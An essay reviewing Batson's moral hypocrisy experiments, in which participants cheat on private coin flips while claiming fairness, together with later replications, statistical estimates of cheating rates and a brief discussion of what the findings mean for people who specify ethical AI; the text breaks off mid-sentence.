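# Moral hypocrisy experiments and what they predict about people who specify ethical AI

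## What is moral hypocrisy, and how can an experiment detect it?

In the task-assignment experiment, a participant, alone in a room, assigns one of two tasks to herself and the other to a stranger. Correct answers on the positive task earn raffle tickets, while the neutral task is dull and earns nothing. The stranger will never learn that anyone made a choice. The participant may take the positive task, give it away, or flip a coin and abide by the result.

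The American social psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues devised this procedure in the 1990s to find out what people want when they act morally. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reported the first three studies, which were small, with 80 female undergraduates in total. Batson believes the experiments uncovered a motive he calls *moral hypocrisy*, the desire to appear moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral where possible. He contrasts it with *moral integrity*, the desire to act on a moral principle for its own sake.

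### A motive, and some things that resemble it

In ordinary speech, a hypocrite is someone who doesn't practise what he preaches, and much research uses the word in roughly that way. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes two common measures. One is whether people make a decision they judge to be wrong, and the other is whether they judge a stranger more harshly than themselves for the same act. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, a December 2025 paper, calls this double standard "interpersonal" hypocrisy and uses "intrapersonal" for saying one thing and doing another.

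These are all mismatches, which an observer can count. Batson defines hypocrisy as a goal, and a mismatch is at most evidence of that goal. A smoker who tells his children not to smoke openly contradicts himself, but he gains no reputation for clean living by it. A person can also have the goal without showing a mismatch. A participant who flips the coin and wins does exactly what a fair person would do, even if she would have ignored the coin had she lost.

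*Overpowered integrity* is a sincere wish to be moral that gives way when acting on it would require a large personal sacrifice. It is harder to tell apart from hypocrisy because in both cases a person endorses fairness and then acts unfairly. The difference is in what the person wanted at the start. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson (2001) report evidence of both.

Later work leaves open the possibility that hypocrites sincerely hold their principles. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 61 people choose between more money with more electric shocks for a stranger and less money with fewer shocks. At least a week later, the participants rated how blameworthy the harmful choices were. Those who most blamed choices they were likely to make themselves were also less willing to squeeze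 a handle to earn money for a stranger, though about as willing as others to squeeze it for themselves. The researchers suggest that aversion to the effort or loss involved in helping may overpower genuine principles. The handle result alone is weak evidence for this, because someone who merely professed the principles would be just as reluctant to work for strangers. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier analysis of the same blame scores, which found that high scorers had felt more guilt and conflict while choosing.

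Batson treats altruism as separate from both moral integrity and moral hypocrisy. Vanessa Carbonell's review of his 2016 book *What's Wrong with Morality?* lists the four motives that he thinks can produce helpful behaviour. Egoism aims at one's own welfare, altruism at another person's, collectivism at a group's, and "principlism", his other name for moral integrity, at upholding a moral principle. Batson's 2011 article of the same title describes moral hypocrisy as a subtle form of egoism. He counts only principlism as moral motivation. If you carry a frail man's groceries because you care about him, you are an altruist, and if you do it to promote the greatest happiness, you show integrity.

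Many philosophers will find this odd. Carbonell points out that it fits poorly with the ethics of care, which puts concern for particular people at the centre of morality, and that a virtue such as compassion could fall on either side of the distinction. The philosopher Joshua May takes a looser view in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (2017), which counts both integrity and altruism as parts of good character. The disagreement is largely about terminology, but it affects how bleak the findings sound, because a person could lack integrity in Batson's sense and still go to great trouble for someone she felt sorry for.

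An unfair choice may also be an oversight. A participant may never have thought about fairness, or may have forgotten which side of the coin stood for which task. But if the mistakes are honest, people should give away the good task after winning the coin flip about as often as they keep it after losing.

### Inferring the motive

Nobody can observe a goal directly, and asking people about their goals reveals little, because a hypocrite and a person of integrity will give the same answer. Batson instead uses a method from his earlier research on altruism. He gets people to do something moral, then changes the circumstances so that the act no longer serves both possible goals equally well, and sees which goal their behaviour serves.

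To study the motive for moral behaviour, researchers first need participants to behave morally. When the researchers did not mention morality in the instructions, 16 of the first 20 participants took the positive task for themselves. In later studies the researchers therefore introduced a *salient standard*, a moral rule brought to a person's attention just before the choice. They told people that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and they supplied a coin for anyone who wished to use it. About half flipped the coin, and the experiments examine their motive for doing so.

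The second step depends on *wiggle room*, meaning ambiguity or privacy that lets a person look fair without being fair. A coin tossed in front of a witness leaves almost none. In private there is plenty. The participant can ignore the result, toss again, or decide afterwards that heads meant the other thing, and all of these count as *fiddling the flip*. Being fair now costs her the positive task half the time, while looking fair costs a flick of the thumb. The possible motives lead to different behaviour:

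| Motive | Rule salient, flip in private | Rule salient, no wiggle room |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity | Flips and abides by the result | The same |
| Moral hypocrisy | Flips, then takes the positive task whatever the result | Acts fairly if the appearance is worth the cost, otherwise drops the pretence |
| Overpowered integrity | Means to abide by the result, gives way if the cost feels too high | Acts fairly while the cost is low, backs out as it rises |
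| Altruism towards the stranger | Gives the positive task away without flipping | The same |
| Self-interest, with no care for appearances | Takes the positive task without flipping | The same |

A single win doesn't show that a participant cheated, since half of all honest flippers win, but a group's win rate can reveal cheating. Suppose that a share *h* of flippers would cheat if they lost. Honest flippers get the positive task half the time and cheaters always get it, so the share of flippers who get it is (1 − *h*)/2 + *h*, or (1 + *h*)/2. With no cheaters, that is 50%. In Batson's studies it was about 90%, which puts *h* at about 0.8. Even small groups can be informative, because ten honest flippers would produce nine or more wins only about once in 93 tries.

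A surplus of wins shows that people cheat on the coin flip, but not whether they meant to from the start, because someone may flip in good faith and discover only on losing how much she minds. To separate the two cases, Batson and his colleagues ran a further study, described in Sie's *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015), in which participants could let the experimenter flip the coin. A hypocrite has good reason to flip it herself. Of those who chose to use a coin, 80% let the experimenter flip it, which the researchers took as a sign that they had at first intended to be fair. When poor performance on the worse task would bring mild electric shocks, the figure fell to 25% and half the participants took the positive task without using a coin, as we would expect from overpowered integrity. The test is imperfect because insisting on a private toss when an impartial one is available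 already looks a little suspicious, so the offer itself may leave participants less room to cheat while appearing fair.

People who misreport a coin flip may be trying to appear moral to others or to themselves. *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* sets out these two rival explanations. The first is *impression management*, knowingly shaping how one looks to other people. The second is *self-deception*, which here means handling the facts so that one never faces the gap between one's conduct and one's standards. To test for self-deception, Batson's group varied *self-awareness*, attention turned on oneself, by putting a mirror in the room. A mirror gives other people no new information, so if it changes what participants do, their view of themselves must play some part.

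All of this assumes that participants accept the rule, and Sie doubts that they do. If two people kneel at the same moment to pick up someone's spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground, an equal chance at it seems called for. If one of them got there first and saw it alone, few of us would say that she owed the latecomer a coin toss. Sie thinks the participant's position is at best ambiguous between these cases. A participant who calls an equal chance the most moral choice may mean only that it would be admirable, like giving more to charity. Sie also finds Batson's idea of truly moral action too narrow. People learn much of morality by taking part in it, much as they learn to move through traffic, and they can act well for reasons they could not put into words.

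This seems right about people who openly take the positive task, since they may not have broken any rule they hold. It is less persuasive about people who flip the coin and then cheat, because they applied the rule to themselves when they chose to flip. Sie also accepts that some of them are deceiving themselves.

### Reasons to expect hypocrisy, and a reason not to

People benefit from seeming moral, because others trust and befriend those they consider fair and avoid those they don't, and because most of us like to think well of ourselves. Being moral brings the same benefits but requires giving something up. Let *b* be the benefit of seeming moral and *c* what a person gives up by being moral. A fair person nets *b* − *c*, while someone who only seems fair nets *b* − *pL*, where *p* is the chance of being found out and *L* is what she would then lose. Hypocrisy leaves her better off whenever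 *pL* is smaller than *c*, and *p* is close to zero in a closed room with an anonymous stranger.

In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers gave a reason to think that *p* could be low elsewhere too. He argued that where deceit is common, natural selection favours those who can spot it, and that deceivers who know they are deceiving tend to show small signs of it. Selection should then favour a degree of self-deception, because deceivers who believe their own story don't show those signs.

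Batson and Collins (2011), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, argue that people who break their own standards also need to deceive themselves as they act to enjoy the full inner rewards of being moral. Someone who knows she is cheating can still win other people's esteem, but she will have trouble respecting herself.

May grants that wanting to look moral to others is egoistic, but he argues that wanting to look moral to oneself already involves integrity, which is a problem for the definition. He doubts that someone who did not care about the rule would feel bad about breaking it in private, or would bother with the coin at all. He concludes that the participants probably act from both self-interest and integrity. However, a person can want to believe she is fair because the belief is pleasant, without caring much whether it is true. Someone who wanted only the belief would prefer not to find out whether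 she had cheated, whereas someone with integrity would want to know. Still, May's argument shows that "hypocrisy" covers much more than cynical pretence, and that hypocrisy directed at oneself may draw on a real attachment to the rule.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank reached the opposite conclusion from the one Trivers's argument suggests. He observed that many of the most valuable partnerships let either party cheat unseen, so people look for partners who would not want to cheat. Guilt and sympathy commit people to honesty even when cheating would benefit them, and these emotions show in the face and manner in ways that are hard to fake. An honest person gives up some safe chances to cheat but gains partners that a cheat never gets. On this view, sincere commitment is the more stable way to keep a good reputation, because over a lifetime *p* is not small and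 *L* includes every partnership that others decline to offer. If almost everyone were honest, though, nobody would bother to check and cheats would prosper again, so Frank's model settles at a mixture of honest people and cheats.

The private room allows a fair comparison of these ideas. Frank's honest people should abide by the coin even there, because a commitment that lapsed whenever nobody was looking would be useless for his purposes. If Trivers is right, many people should cheat on the flip and still feel they were fair. Frank expects a mixture of honest and dishonest people, so no single percentage could refute him, but a very high rate of cheating would mean that his honest type is rarer than one might hope.

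### Why the motive matters for AI

A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, and an *ethical specification* is whatever the principal writes, selects or sets to make the system act ethically. *Intent alignment* is the aim that the system tries to do what its principal wants. *Value alignment* is the aim that it acts on good values, whatever its principal wants. Partly because intent alignment leaves the ethics to the principal, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (on existential risk from artificial general intelligence) favours aligning AI with democratically determined values instead. Value alignment also depends on human motives, since somebody has to choose the values. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* remarks that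 most people who seem excited about value alignment mean alignment to their own values. The claim that an AI which does what people want will also act ethically assumes that people who ask for ethics want it. If some of them want to appear ethical without making the sacrifices that being ethical requires, a perfectly intent-aligned AI will help them do that.

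## What do people do when they can flip a coin in private?

Each participant arrived believing that the researchers were studying how rewards affect performance. According to the cover story, as Sie retells it, good work on the positive task earned tickets for a $30 raffle, on top of the payment for taking part, and dividing the tasks would help the researchers test a second idea.

The stranger, who would supposedly think the tasks had been assigned by chance, did not exist. This let the researchers give every participant the same unknown partner, and no real stranger got the dull task because of someone else's choice.

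In the first study, each participant was alone behind a closed door and had only the two tasks to consider. The second study added the rule about equal chances to the instructions and provided a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper. Afterwards, participants rated how morally right their choice had been on a scale from 1 to 9.

Participants who gave up the positive task faced some boredom and missed out on a few tickets for a $30 prize, which is too little to excuse much unfairness. The experimenters presented the rule about equal chances as other people's opinion and did not tell participants to follow it, so anyone who preferred to take the positive task could do so openly. Those who flipped the coin had chosen a fair procedure voluntarily, so if they then ignored the result, that suggests hypocrisy.

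### Three small studies

In Study 1 of Batson et al., which did not mention morality, 16 of the 20 women gave themselves the positive task, but only one of the 20 said afterwards that doing so was the most moral choice. Ignorance of what was moral therefore doesn't explain what they did. Sie reports that those who favoured themselves rated their choice 4.4 on average, just below the middle of the scale, while those who gave the positive task away averaged 8.4. The first group evidently saw nothing to be proud of in their choice, but they didn't rate it as seriously wrong, which fits Sie's suspicion that many of them saw fairness here as admirable rather than required.

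Of the 20 women in Study 2, ten flipped the coin and ten did not. Nine in each group took the positive task, though a fair coin would have given it to only about five of the ten who flipped.

The appeal to fairness did not appear to help the stranger. If every flipper had abided by the coin, about 14 of the 20 women would have ended up with the positive task, five of them from the flippers and nine from the rest. Instead, 18 did, compared with 16 when nobody had mentioned fairness, a difference too small to mean anything.

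The coin changed how the women saw themselves, or at least what they wrote on the form. Flippers who took the positive task rated their choice 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for non-flippers who took it. Defever (2016) summarises this study and its successors in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, and reports that flippers also felt prouder and less guilty than people who had taken the positive task without flipping.

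About five of the ten flippers would have won honestly, and they had good reason to rate themselves highly. Suppose that exactly five won and each gave herself the maximum of 9. Nine ratings with an average of 7.11 add up to 64, so the four who cheated would have 19 points between them, or 4.75 each. That is still above the 3.56 average of the people who openly took the positive task. But if six had won honestly and rated themselves 9, the other three would average only 3.33. So the cheats probably rated themselves above the people who openly took the task, but the averages don't prove it. Batson's later experiments with labelled coins test this directly, because they let the researchers see who had cheated.

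In Study 3, the fair method was an assignment made by the experimenter instead of a private coin toss, and participants could accept it or not. The participants (40 women, if the total for the three studies is 80) were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the positive task. This result doesn't depend on guessing what a coin showed. Someone who accepts an assignment because it is impartial should accept it whichever task it gives them, so the difference in acceptance rates suggests that people used impartiality when it suited them.

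Study 3, however, is weaker evidence of hypocrisy in Batson's sense. Participants who turned down an unfavourable assignment gave up the appearance of fairness as well as fairness itself, and those who accepted a favourable one did nothing wrong. In Study 2, people do seem to have claimed credit for a fair procedure while refusing to be bound by it, so the case for hypocrisy depends heavily on how much we can learn from ten coin tosses.

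### How many of them cheated?

Ten tosses of a fair coin produce nine or more wins only about 1% of the time (11 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes). The ten flippers could have been honest and lucky, but that would be a strange coincidence.

Ruling out perfect honesty is easier than saying how much cheating there was. The best single estimate of *h*, the share of flippers who would cheat if they lost, remains 0.8, but other values could easily have produced the same result:

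| Share of losers who cheat (*h*) | Expected share of flippers taking the positive task | Chance that nine or more of ten take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 24.4% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 73.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If only half of the losers cheated, an experiment like this would still yield nine or more self-assignments about one time in four, so such a result would not be very surprising. But *h* cannot have been exactly 1 in this group, since one flipper gave the positive task away.

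A 95% confidence interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from 55.5% to 99.7% for nine out of ten. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result of nine or more would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring, and if it were at the upper end, a result of nine or fewer would have the same chance. Since *h* is twice the rate minus one, its interval runs from 0.11 to 0.99. Study 2 alone is therefore compatible with anything from about one loser in nine cheating to practically all of them cheating.

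More flippers would narrow the interval for *h* considerably. It would run from 0.37 to 0.98 with 18 self-assignments out of 20, and from 0.65 to 0.90 with 90 out of 100. The evidence for a high rate of cheating therefore comes more from repeated experiments than from the original ten women. Defever reports that 85–90% of flippers in Batson's experiments took the positive task, which corresponds to an *h* of 0.7 to 0.8, and that 161 students in his own study showed a similar pattern of self-interest.

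*h* applies only to people who flipped the coin, so it is higher than the share of all participants who cheated. Half of the participants never flipped, and about half of the flippers probably won, so the share of all participants who cheated is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. Sie gives a similar figure, a quarter of participants or slightly fewer. Only 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of all participants flipped and would have accepted a loss. This is at the bottom of the range that Carbonell gives for the studies in Batson's book, in which between 10% and 32% of participants showed moral integrity. The other 70% or so of the women in Study 2 took the positive task without flipping, gave it away without flipping, or flipped and won.

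Every way of manipulating the flip counts towards *h*, including tossing again. If every flipper tossed up to three times and stopped at the first win, 87.5% of them would get the positive task, and each of those winners could truthfully say that the coin had come up in her favour. A figure near 90% therefore doesn't prove that most losers lied outright, but it does show that the procedure flippers followed was much less fair than a single toss.

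*h* also does not measure how far people would go, because a coin toss allows only one lie of a fixed and rather small size. May points to experiments, mostly by the psychologist Dan Ariely and his collaborators, in which people could get more cash by overstating how many of 20 maths problems they had solved. In one of these, participants who could not cheat solved about four problems on average, and those who could cheat claimed about six. Most of the excess came from many people adding a little, although they could have claimed far more. The two results are consistent. If most people will take a small dishonest advantage when they can excuse it to themselves, then an experiment that offers only a small advantage will find that most people take it. This does not imply that four people in five would take a larger one, such as keeping a stranger's wallet.

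### Why nobody can point to the cheats

Suppose ten people flip and the true value of *h* is 0.8, so eight would cheat if they lost and two would not. If half of each group wins, four of the eight have no need to cheat, and the other four lose but take the positive task anyway. Of the two honest people, one wins and keeps the positive task, and the other loses and gives it away. Nine of the ten people therefore assign themselves the positive task, as in Study 2.

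Five of the nine flippers with the positive task really did win it, so accusing one of them at random of cheating would be wrong more often than right. In general, the chance that a flipper with the positive task won it honestly is 1/(1 + *h*), which is at least one half even if every loser cheats (*h* = 1).

Only four of the nine cheated, but eight would have done so if the coin had gone against them. Cheats are therefore a minority if we count acts, but a large majority if we count dispositions. Batson's claim is about motives, so dispositions matter to him, including those of the four people who won the flip and had no need to cheat. The only person whose honesty is fairly clear is the woman who flipped the coin and gave the positive task away. She gained nothing from the coin, and it is hard to think why she would have ignored a win.

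The method depends partly on this anonymity, because a participant who knew that the experimenter could check her result would have less room to cheat and might well behave better. But anonymity also means that Study 2 cannot link a person's cheating to anything else about her, such as her own moral rating. The study also cannot show when she decided to cheat, because a woman who planned all along to ignore a loss adds the same amount to *h* as one who looked for excuses only after losing.

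### When losing the toss means electric shocks

In a later study, Batson, Tsang and Thompson made the worse task much more unpleasant by adding mild electric shocks for poor performance. Participants again had a coin and a private room, but only 30% flipped the coin, and everyone who flipped it took the better task.

Overpowered integrity could explain both why fewer people flipped the coin and why every flipper kept the better task. Hypocrisy would also explain the second result, but not the first. Someone who plans from the start to ignore a loss doesn't intend to receive the shocks, so they give her little reason not to flip. If all flippers were like this, about half of the participants should have gone on flipping. Someone who means to abide by the result, however, now faces an even chance of the shocks. If she thinks ahead, she may decide that she can't promise that much and leave the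 coin alone. If she doesn't, she may flip in good faith, lose, and find that she is no longer willing to abide by the result.

Hypocrisy could explain this. A person who wants only to appear moral has less need of a coin when she has a good excuse, and few people would think badly of someone for avoiding pain. Perhaps those who would have flipped to look fair decided they no longer needed to. On this account, the shocks made open self-interest more respectable rather than overwhelming anyone's principles. The 30% who still flipped would then be the people who cared most about looking fair, and it is discouraging that all of them ended up with the better task.

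I doubt that these figures can decide between the two accounts. Even the fall in flipping may be due to chance. If there were 20 people in each version, random variation alone would produce a difference as large as that between ten flippers and six about one time in three. Every flipper won, but it's hard to judge that result without knowing how many there were. Three honest flippers would all win one time in eight, and six would all win one time in 64. Better evidence for overpowered integrity comes from the version in which most coin users let the experimenter flip, except when the worse task involved shocks.

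The two explanations may well be true of different people, or of the same person when the stakes differ. But overpowered integrity is a less convincing explanation when only a raffle is at stake. Someone who abandons their principles to avoid a few minutes of boredom didn't hold them very strongly, and it becomes hard to distinguish a weak wish to be fair from a wish to seem fair.

### Who reaches for the coin

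Batson and his colleagues compared participants' behaviour with their scores on an index of personal moral responsibility. Higher scorers were more likely to flip the coin, with a correlation of 0.40. This is about what we would see if seven of ten high scorers flipped and three of ten low scorers did. Among those who flipped, though, higher scorers were no more likely to assign the tasks fairly.

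People who thought of themselves as responsible were more likely to flip the coin, but the stranger was no better off for it. Batson's account predicts this pattern if a sense of responsibility mostly strengthens the wish to appear moral. The pattern may also reflect how the index works. People can describe themselves as responsible on a questionnaire, or flip a coin and ignore the result, without giving anything up, so the same wish to look good could make both more likely.

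The finding about fairness after the flip is much less secure than the finding about flipping. In a group of 20, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, which includes both no correlation and a strong one. Detecting a correlation is harder still when nine of ten flippers take the positive task, as in Study 2, because the outcome barely varies. About half of the flippers will also have won honestly, whatever their characters. Suppose that 60% of highly responsible people who lose the flip cheat, compared with 90% of others, a difference that would matter a great deal to the stranger. Then 80% of the highly responsible flippers would take the positive task, compared with 95% of the others. Researchers would need about 75 flippers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, or some 300 participants in total if only half of them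 flip.

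## Do people who cheat the coin deceive themselves?

A participant who loses the coin flip and takes the positive task anyway has broken a rule she applied to herself. She may know this and hope that nobody else finds out, or she may have found a way not to notice.

*Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways a participant who cheats the coin might avoid noticing that she has broken her own moral standard. She could misperceive what she did as moral, for instance by deciding after the toss that heads had stood for her all along, and so believe that she had won. Or she could avoid comparing what she did with her standard. She would know that the coin had favoured the stranger, and would agree if asked that a coin toss is the fairest method, but she would not think about the two together. This takes less effort than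 changing what she believes about the toss, since she only has to turn her attention to the raffle.

### Labelling the coin

An ordinary coin makes it easy to misinterpret the result, because neither side shows which task it stands for. The researchers removed this ambiguity by labelling each side with its outcome. If flippers had been cheating mainly by mixing up heads and tails, the labels should have brought the share who took the positive task down towards 50%. But 86% of the flippers of the labelled coin still took it, which gives an *h* of 0.72, only slightly lower than the 0.8 from the original ten flippers.

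Batson's group concluded that the more important strategy was to avoid comparing one's behavior with one's moral standards. Their next study also supported this, since people who flipped the coin behaved more fairly when there was a mirror in the room.

The labels leave other explanations open, though. A participant can see from them that she has lost, but she can still decide that the toss does not count, because the coin bounced off the table or the first throw was for practice, and toss again. The labels also would not stop someone who was cheating knowingly. So the 86% is evidence that flippers avoid the comparison only if we already assume that they are deceiving themselves somehow.

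### Sixteen people who fiddled the flip

In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) put coloured labels on the coin and had hidden observers note the result. This let them tell honest winners from cheats, which was impossible in the original study. Of the sixteen participants who cheated, five tossed the coin, lost, and ignored the result. Seven rigged the toss, for example by tossing again. The other four never tossed the coin but said they had.

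The four who falsely said they had tossed the coin seem to have been managing others' impressions of them rather than deceiving themselves. Anyone could take the positive task without tossing the coin, so the false claim gained them only credit for being fair. They are also unlikely to have sincerely misremembered whether they had tossed a coin a few minutes earlier.

Tossing again is stranger, because the participants thought they were alone. Someone who wanted only to fool the experimenter could have claimed a win without a second toss. A second toss makes more sense if she wants to be able to tell herself that the coin gave her the task. She may just dislike telling outright lies, but then she still cares about what she does when nobody can see her.

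Counting only the people caught cheating overstates the share who would invent a toss. The observers would have caught the four who never tossed the coin whether or not it would have favored them, but they caught the other twelve only because those people lost the toss. About twelve more people with the same dispositions probably won and had no need to cheat. On that estimate, people who would invent a toss make up four of the 28 willing to cheat, or 14%, rather than a quarter.

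Sixteen people is a small group, but a larger experiment found the same kinds of cheating. Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues, in *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, asked people to toss a virtual coin once on their own phones and report the colour. Participants earned a $5 bonus for reporting white and nothing extra for black. They could use any coin-tossing website, but the instructions named one belonging to the researchers, who could see every toss made there. Anyone who reported white within five seconds without visiting that site could not have tossed at all. The researchers left out slower participants who did not use their site, since some might have tossed a coin elsewhere.

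| Study | Tossed, lost and took the reward | Rigged or repeated the toss | Never tossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, Thompson and Chen | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Pascual-Ezama and colleagues, laboratory (93 people) | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Pascual-Ezama and colleagues, online (85 people) | 3 | 3 | 21 |

In the laboratory, 21 of the 42 people who lost their first coin toss reported the loss. Online, only about six of the 22 who tossed and lost cheated, but nearly as many people again skipped the toss altogether. The online log may have missed some cheating, because roughly 42 of the 64 people who used the site won their first toss, which would happen by luck in only one or two of every hundred samples.

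These participants had less to be hypocritical about than Batson's did. The instructions told them to toss the coin, so they earned no credit for choosing a fair method, and the bonus came from the researchers rather than from another participant. Someone who skipped the toss had to lie to get paid. The experiment therefore can't show how many people invent a toss to look fair. It does show that Batson's students weren't the only people who repeat a toss. Of the 21 people who cheated after losing in the laboratory, nine tossed again, although lying would have been quicker.

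### What the ratings can show

Participants in the study with hidden observers also rated how moral their choice had been. The two groups that treated the stranger fairly averaged 8.50 and 7.45. People who openly took the positive task averaged 3.89, and those who cheated on the coin flip averaged 5.56.

The 1997 averages included people who won the coin flip honestly, so they didn't show how the cheats alone rated themselves. With the honest winners removed, the cheats still rated themselves higher than people who openly gave themselves the better task, even though the cheats had been just as unfair to the stranger and had also been dishonest.

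The cheats' rating of 5.56 could reflect a sincere belief in their own fairness or an effort to appear fair to the experimenter, who was going to read the form. Someone who had deceived herself into believing that she had won would want to give the same high rating as a real winner, and so would someone who had knowingly pretended to win.

On average, the cheats instead rated themselves about halfway between the people who openly took the task and the lower of the two fair groups. This suggests that many of them had some idea that they had done something wrong and let it show in their ratings. But the average would be the same if half of them had rated themselves about 7.5, like a fair participant, and the other half about 3.6, slightly below the people who took the task openly. With only 16 cheats, who cheated in at least three ways, we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

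A rating also combines a belief about what happened with an opinion about how bad it was. A woman might remember that she lost the toss and still give herself a 6 because she at least considered being fair. That is generous, but she isn't mistaken about any fact. To learn whether cheats deceive themselves, we need to observe their behavior, preferably before they have done anything they might want to excuse.

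### Do they plan to cheat?

*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz, 2014) argues that people who cheat the coin know they are cheating. The researchers adapted Batson's procedure to the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Their three studies had 256 participants in total.

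In their first study, dictators could let a private coin flip decide the division. Irlenbusch (2013) reported in a seminar abstract before publication that 26 of the 64 dictators chose to flip, and all 26 ended up with the division that favoured themselves. By chance, 26 honest flippers would all get that result about once in 67 million tries. The 95% confidence interval for *h* runs from 0.74 to 1, which is much narrower than any interval the data from the original ten flippers could give.

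In the third study, 32 dictators had the option of flipping a coin whose result they couldn't rig, and only four (12.5%) did. When dictators could fudge the result, 41% flipped. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred.

This fits a plan to cheat well. Let *u* be the share of people who choose a coin they can rig. If everyone who would cheat after a loss plans it in advance, none of them has a reason to choose a binding coin, so the share who choose one should fall to (1 − *h*)*u*. With *u* at 41% and *h* at 0.74 or more, that is at most 11%, or three or four dictators out of 32. If the cheats had all begun in good faith, about 13 of the 32 should have chosen the binding coin.

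The third study does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. It shows that most flippers wanted a coin they could fudge, but self-deceivers would want one too, because nobody can persuade herself that she won a toss when a machine displays the loss, and it is much harder to avoid thinking about a standard when the procedure enforces it. A person might also flip without any plan, knowing she can decide later what to do about a loss. The study is therefore good evidence against a sincere intention to abide by the coin, but little evidence about whether people admit to themselves that they lack one.

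The other evidence for impression management concerns personality. In the researchers' first two studies, hypocrites placed a high value on conformity, meaning that they cared about meeting social expectations. One of these studies involved a more blatant mismatch, in which people chose one way when the choice had no consequences and another way when it affected their payoffs. People who valued universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, showed more integrity. The researchers take conformity as a sign of wanting to look moral to others. They may well be right, but someone who cares about meeting expectations presumably also likes to think that she meets them, so the link is suggestive at best.

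An earlier conference version of the work, *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* (2013), included a fourth study that reduced hypocrisy by making people more aware of how common it was in their situation. Impression management easily explains this, because there is little point in pretending to be fair if everyone recognises the pretence. But self-deception could also explain it, because knowing about the pretence might make it harder for people to fool themselves.

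### Or do they hope to win?

In Lin and Miller's (2021) account, the cheats mean well until they lose. Their four studies, which Lin summarises in INSEAD Knowledge's *We All Want to Be Good*, start from the observation that a participant does best by winning the toss, because she then gets the better task with a clear conscience. On this view, people flip because they hope to win, and they look for a reason to take the better task anyway only after they lose. Their reason is that flipping was optional, so they could have taken the better task from the start.

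The person was sincere about flipping the coin and hadn't thought much about losing. This resembles overpowered integrity, except that she abandons her principles even though keeping them wouldn't require a large sacrifice.

In the first study, people rated on a seven-point scale how happy they would be with each way of assigning the tasks. They gave 5.91 to winning the better task by a toss, 5.24 to taking it openly and 3.58 to losing it by a toss. Lin and Miller use these ratings to explain why the coin is attractive. But the ratings also pose a problem for this explanation, because a fair toss that one intends to respect has an average rating of (5.91 + 3.58)/2, or about 4.75, which is less than the 5.24 for simply taking the task. Someone who cared only about this sort of happiness should flip only if she thought her chance of winning was above 71%, or if she expected to be able to get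 out of a loss. So people who flip in good faith must either be rather optimistic or care about fairness for reasons the happiness ratings don't capture.

The second study suggests that many do care. After a reminder that people consider a coin toss the fairest method, 495 of 804 participants (62%) let an automated randomiser decide who would get a task with a possible $10 bonus. The researchers had told them that its decision would be final, so nobody could have chosen it in order to cheat.

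In the third study, people judged it more justifiable to ignore a toss when the toss was optional than when it was compulsory. This supports the claim that people find "I could have just taken it" a decent excuse. The excuse changes what a person thinks the coin obliged her to do, rather than the facts or her attention to them, so it differs from both of Batson's strategies. Rustichini and Villeval (2014) describe something similar in economic games, where self-serving people may adjust their judgements to fit their behaviour, possibly without realising it, to keep a good opinion of themselves.

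The fourth study let participants either click on a randomiser or skip it and take the better task, and 54% clicked. Among those who lost and then assigned the tasks as if following the randomiser, about half honestly gave the stranger the better task and the rest kept it for themselves. Some of the other losers went back and "un-clicked" the randomiser, then took the better task as though they had never used it. Winners were much less likely to un-click, so careless clicking alone does not explain it.

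Impression management alone doesn't easily explain the un-clickers. They could have misreported the result and looked fair, as other losers did. Instead they gave up the appearance of fairness, which suggests that they would rather be openly selfish than lie. But this doesn't prove that they began with good intentions. If they knew in advance that they could undo the click, they could gamble without risking the better task, and have a clear conscience if they won.

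In Lin and Miller's experiment, 62% of people accepted a binding coin, compared with 12.5% in the experiment by Lönnqvist and his co-authors. Random variation can't explain a difference that size. The experiments differed in several ways, and the most important may be what participants stood to lose. Lönnqvist's dictators risked losing money they could simply have kept, while Lin and Miller's participants risked losing only the chance of a bonus. Likewise, when Batson's group offered to flip the coin for participants, the threat of electric shocks made coin users much less willing to accept. People seem willing to bind themselves when they have little to lose, but start to want a way out when they could lose more.

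If this is right, neither account is true of people in general. But it doesn't explain everything. The stakes in Lin and Miller's fourth study were apparently modest, yet about half of the losers who kept up the appearance of following the randomiser cheated.

### Whose good opinion do they want?

A person who wants to think well of herself may act differently from one who wants to impress others, so several researchers have tried changing one concern at a time. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, changed how people felt about themselves. In three online studies, 1,151 participants assigned a five-minute arithmetic task and a twenty-minute one, taking one themselves and giving the other to an anonymous partner. They could choose the short task, choose the long one, or use a randomiser. Beforehand, some of them recalled a time when they had behaved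 better than someone else, or received a fake personality result that made them feel morally superior.

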